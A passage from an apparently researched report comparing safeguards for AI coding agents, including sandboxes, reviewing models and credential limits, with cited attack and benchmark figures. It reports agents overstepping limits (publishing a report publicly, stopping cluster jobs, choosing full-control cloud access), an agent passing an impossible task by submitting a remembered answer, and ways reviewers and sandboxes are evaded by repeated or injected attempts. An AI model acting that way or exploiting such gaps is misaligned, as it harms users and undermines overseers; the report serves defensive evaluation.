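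A second preprint measured a larger benefit from a sandbox. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, used 313 cases to test eight versions of a system that checks an agent's proposed actions. Two versions differed only in whether they had an operating-system sandbox. Attacks succeeded 30.8 percent of the time without the sandbox and 7.7 percent with it. The version with the sandbox refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks.

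The sandbox therefore blocked three quarters of the attacks that had still succeeded in Jing's test, but only 10 of 66 in the broker test. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Many of Jing's cases try to delete or change protected parts of the system, which a sandbox is good at preventing, while the broker test includes many attempts to read secrets and plant files. Jing's figure is also partly a prediction, because the main comparison used a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate of 7.6 percent was almost the same as predicted, but the outcomes of individual cases often differed.

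Jing also had three language models judge 150 of the cases, using a prompt that required explicit approval for dangerous actions. The models allowed 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. One treated a bare request to execute an action as approval. All three had only a general prompt, without the detailed rules and session history that auto mode's reviewer receives, so the result does not measure auto mode's performance.

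### How restrictions affect ordinary work

Whether developers keep a sandbox on depends partly on how much work it prevents. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running twelve coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling software and setting up servers. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

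Under the first policy, the agent had administrator rights, an open network connection and a writable file system. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only, limited the network to 205 domains used by developers, and blocked any way of regaining privileges. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages.

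All twelve agents did worse under the strictest policy. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, but Grok 4.5's average cost per task rose by 167.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16.0 percent, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy, for example because the instructions required installing a program in a protected folder. Across all agents, the results on the other 82 were:

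| Outcome, percent of runs | No restrictions | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

About three quarters of the drop in success had already occurred when the agents lost administrator rights. Agents on developers' laptops usually run under an ordinary account, so the 1.8-point difference between the last two columns is a better guide to how much a sandbox would reduce their success rate. The comparison is still rough, because a laptop user can often obtain administrator rights when a task needs them, and the restricted agents also spent more.

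The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strictest policy and agents needed a different approach. Their success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, the rate barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. A team could therefore predict much of the loss by trying its usual build and test steps inside the sandbox before letting an agent work there.

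Davidovich and colleagues count the actions the policy blocked but don't score whether agents complied with it. A third of the 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy included at least one blocked action. Runs that hit a network block had 10.5 network refusals on average, and about 62 percent of all network refusals were repeat attempts to reach an already blocked destination. Many of these may be automatic retries by package tools, so they don't prove that the agents were deliberately testing the policy's limits.

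Blocked agents usually looked for workarounds. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks by GPT-5.6 Luna and attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data. The policy made one task impossible, but 13 runs still passed because the agent submitted the exact expected number. In one run they describe, the agent never obtained the data it was supposed to count and may have remembered the answer from training.

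Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for the study. The study measures the drawbacks of restrictions but doesn't test how well they prevent damage.

### Expected damage

A simple formula shows why a lower miss rate and a tighter boundary are different improvements:

expected damage = dangerous attempts × miss rate × damage the boundary permits per attempt

Suppose an agent attempts three dangerous actions, each of which could do up to $100,000 of damage, mostly by destroying a company's database. A reviewing model misses 17 percent of dangerous actions. A sandbox without the database password limits the damage to $2,000 per attempt, the cost of redoing some work. The dollar figures are invented.

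| Safeguard | Expected damage if the sandbox keeps the database out of reach | Expected damage if the task needs the database |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Reviewing model | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Sandbox | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $1,020 | $51,000 |

Halving the reviewer's miss rate would lower $51,000 to $25,500. In the first column, the sandbox does better than that without a reviewer. In the second column, the sandbox makes no difference, because the agent needs the password to do its job and anything it does with that password happens on another machine.

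A working sandbox prevents more damage than a reviewer when the share of possible damage that an agent can still do inside it is smaller than the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer misses 17 percent of harmful actions, the sandbox does better if it prevents more than 83 percent of the possible damage. This comparison assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss mild and serious actions, which no published test establishes.

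### When misses are not independent

If each of the three attempts has an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, so under the same assumption, an agent that made only dangerous attempts would have a 43 percent chance of getting one through before that happened.

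Real misses may well be correlated. If the reviewer treats a loose remark as permission, it can do the same for every later attempt in the session. If it lacks information about who owns a cluster job, it will still lack it on the next attempt. In the extreme case, the three attempts either all get past the reviewer or are all blocked, and the chance of any success is 17 percent, instead of 43 percent if misses are independent. The average number of successes is 0.51 either way, so the expected damage is the same but concentrated in fewer, worse sessions.

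An attacker can also exploit correlation by finding one attack that works and repeating it, as with the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise. An average over many different attacks is almost irrelevant to such an attack.

Even with settings meant to minimize variation, the three models' verdicts agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time when Jing gave them the same case repeatedly. An agent might therefore get an identical action approved on a second try. Repetition also helps attackers who change their approach. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. That benchmark measures the agent's own resistance to hostile text, not a reviewer's.

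A sandbox reduces the last term of the formula, the damage. If the sandbox has no flaw for the agent to find, it blocks the tenth attempt to delete a file outside the workspace just as it blocked the first. But if the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox, the reviewer's miss rate applies to that request, and after a wrong approval the larger damage figure applies again.

### The case for a reviewing model as the default

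Anthropic based its August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default on a comparison with what users did before. Many clicked through prompts or turned them off, and paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewing model did. Users don't have to write rules, list folders or install anything to benefit from auto mode. Garner Health, a healthcare company, turned it on for all 550 employees and no longer depends on manually maintained command allowlists. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

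A reviewing model can also judge actions that isolation has to permit. Anthropic describes three cases from its own staff's work in which auto mode blocked Claude. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

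Egress rules might have stopped the agent in the first case. The other two cases involved remote systems that the agent had permission to use, so a sandbox on the developer's computer would not have stopped it. Tighter credentials could have prevented both, but someone would have had to set them up beforehand. Three successes that a vendor chose to publish are not evidence of how often the reviewer fails, but they do show that it can stop some actions that a local sandbox can't.

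Trębacz and colleagues add that constant interruptions can undermine isolation, because users who tire of approving every exit from the sandbox may switch to Full Access, which removes it. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that starts with "python" to run outside the sandbox. A reviewing model can handle approval requests and make the sandbox tolerable enough to leave on. This supports combining the reviewer with the sandbox, as Codex does.

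### The case for isolation first

In a May 2026 essay, three months before it changed the default, Anthropic described auto mode as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one." It advised developers to contain the agent through its environment first and steer the model's behaviour second. It reasoned that any safeguard based on a model's judgment will sometimes fail, and that a fixed boundary still applies when it does.

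Anthropic cites the phishing exercise and the leak through an allowed connection in Claude Cowork as evidence for this. The leak also shows that a boundary has to be specific, because it happened even though Cowork already had a virtual machine and an allowlist.

The isolation-first approach has drawbacks that a miss rate doesn't measure. Someone has to decide which files, hosts and credentials each task needs, some tools stop working, and agents may spend more time and money on workarounds. A developer who gives up and turns the sandbox off loses its protection. Planted files and authorized changes to remote systems also remain dangerous even when the sandbox works.

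The evidence shows no conflict between the May statement and the August decision. The August tests compare auto mode with manual approval, with no checks at all, and with OpenAI's product, but not with Claude Code's own sandbox. They support replacing approval prompts with a reviewing model, but they don't show whether users can do without isolation. The May essay also says that auto mode is designed to compensate where isolation isn't available.

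Anthropic said auto mode's reviewing model belonged inside a sandbox, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so many people now have the model without the sandbox. That may still be safer than how they worked before. Anthropic has not published a direct comparison, which would give the same agent the same tasks with auto mode alone, the sandbox alone, and both, then measure the damage and the unfinished work.

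### Safeguards against the five kinds of damage

In this table, "untested" means that no research cited here measured the safeguard separately against that kind of damage, so the rating is a judgment based on how the safeguard works. The tester study covered permission prompts but did not report results by kind of damage. The attack counts all come from *Names Are Not Objects* and can be compared with one another. The other figures come from different tests.

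| Safeguard | Loss in the workspace | Damage elsewhere on the computer | Disclosure of secrets | Changes to remote systems | Planted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Weak, untested | Weak, untested | Weak, untested | Weak, untested | Weak, untested |
| Command filter | Weak: filters allowed 9 to 47 of 55 misleading commands in *ParseGap* | Weak: 4 of 5 attacks succeeded | Weak: 26 of 31 attacks succeeded | Weak, untested | None: 8 of 8 attacks succeeded |
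| Reviewing model | Weak against hidden effects: harm in 62.7% of tasks | Moderate, untested | Strong against synthetic leaks: 5.7% missed | Weak on ambiguous requests: 70.3% missed | Weak, untested |
| Command sandbox, with allowlist | Little: it permits writing there | Strong for shell commands: 2 of 5 attacks succeeded, both through the file tool | Weak when reading is open: 25 of 31 attacks succeeded | None once the service is allowed, untested | None: 8 of 8 attacks succeeded |
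| Container or virtual machine | Strong if it holds a copy, untested | Strong, untested | Strong for secrets kept outside, untested | Depends on the credentials inside, untested | None once the code leaves, untested |
| Egress rules | No effect | No effect | Partial: 2 disguised leaks passed through an allowed address | Partial, untested | No effect |
| Credential scope | No effect | No effect | Limits the use of a stolen key, untested | Strong, untested | No effect |
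| Full broker system (prototype) | Untested | Strong: 0 of 5 attacks succeeded | Strong: 2 of 31 succeeded, 6 held for review | Untested | Strong: 0 of 8 succeeded, 5 held for review |
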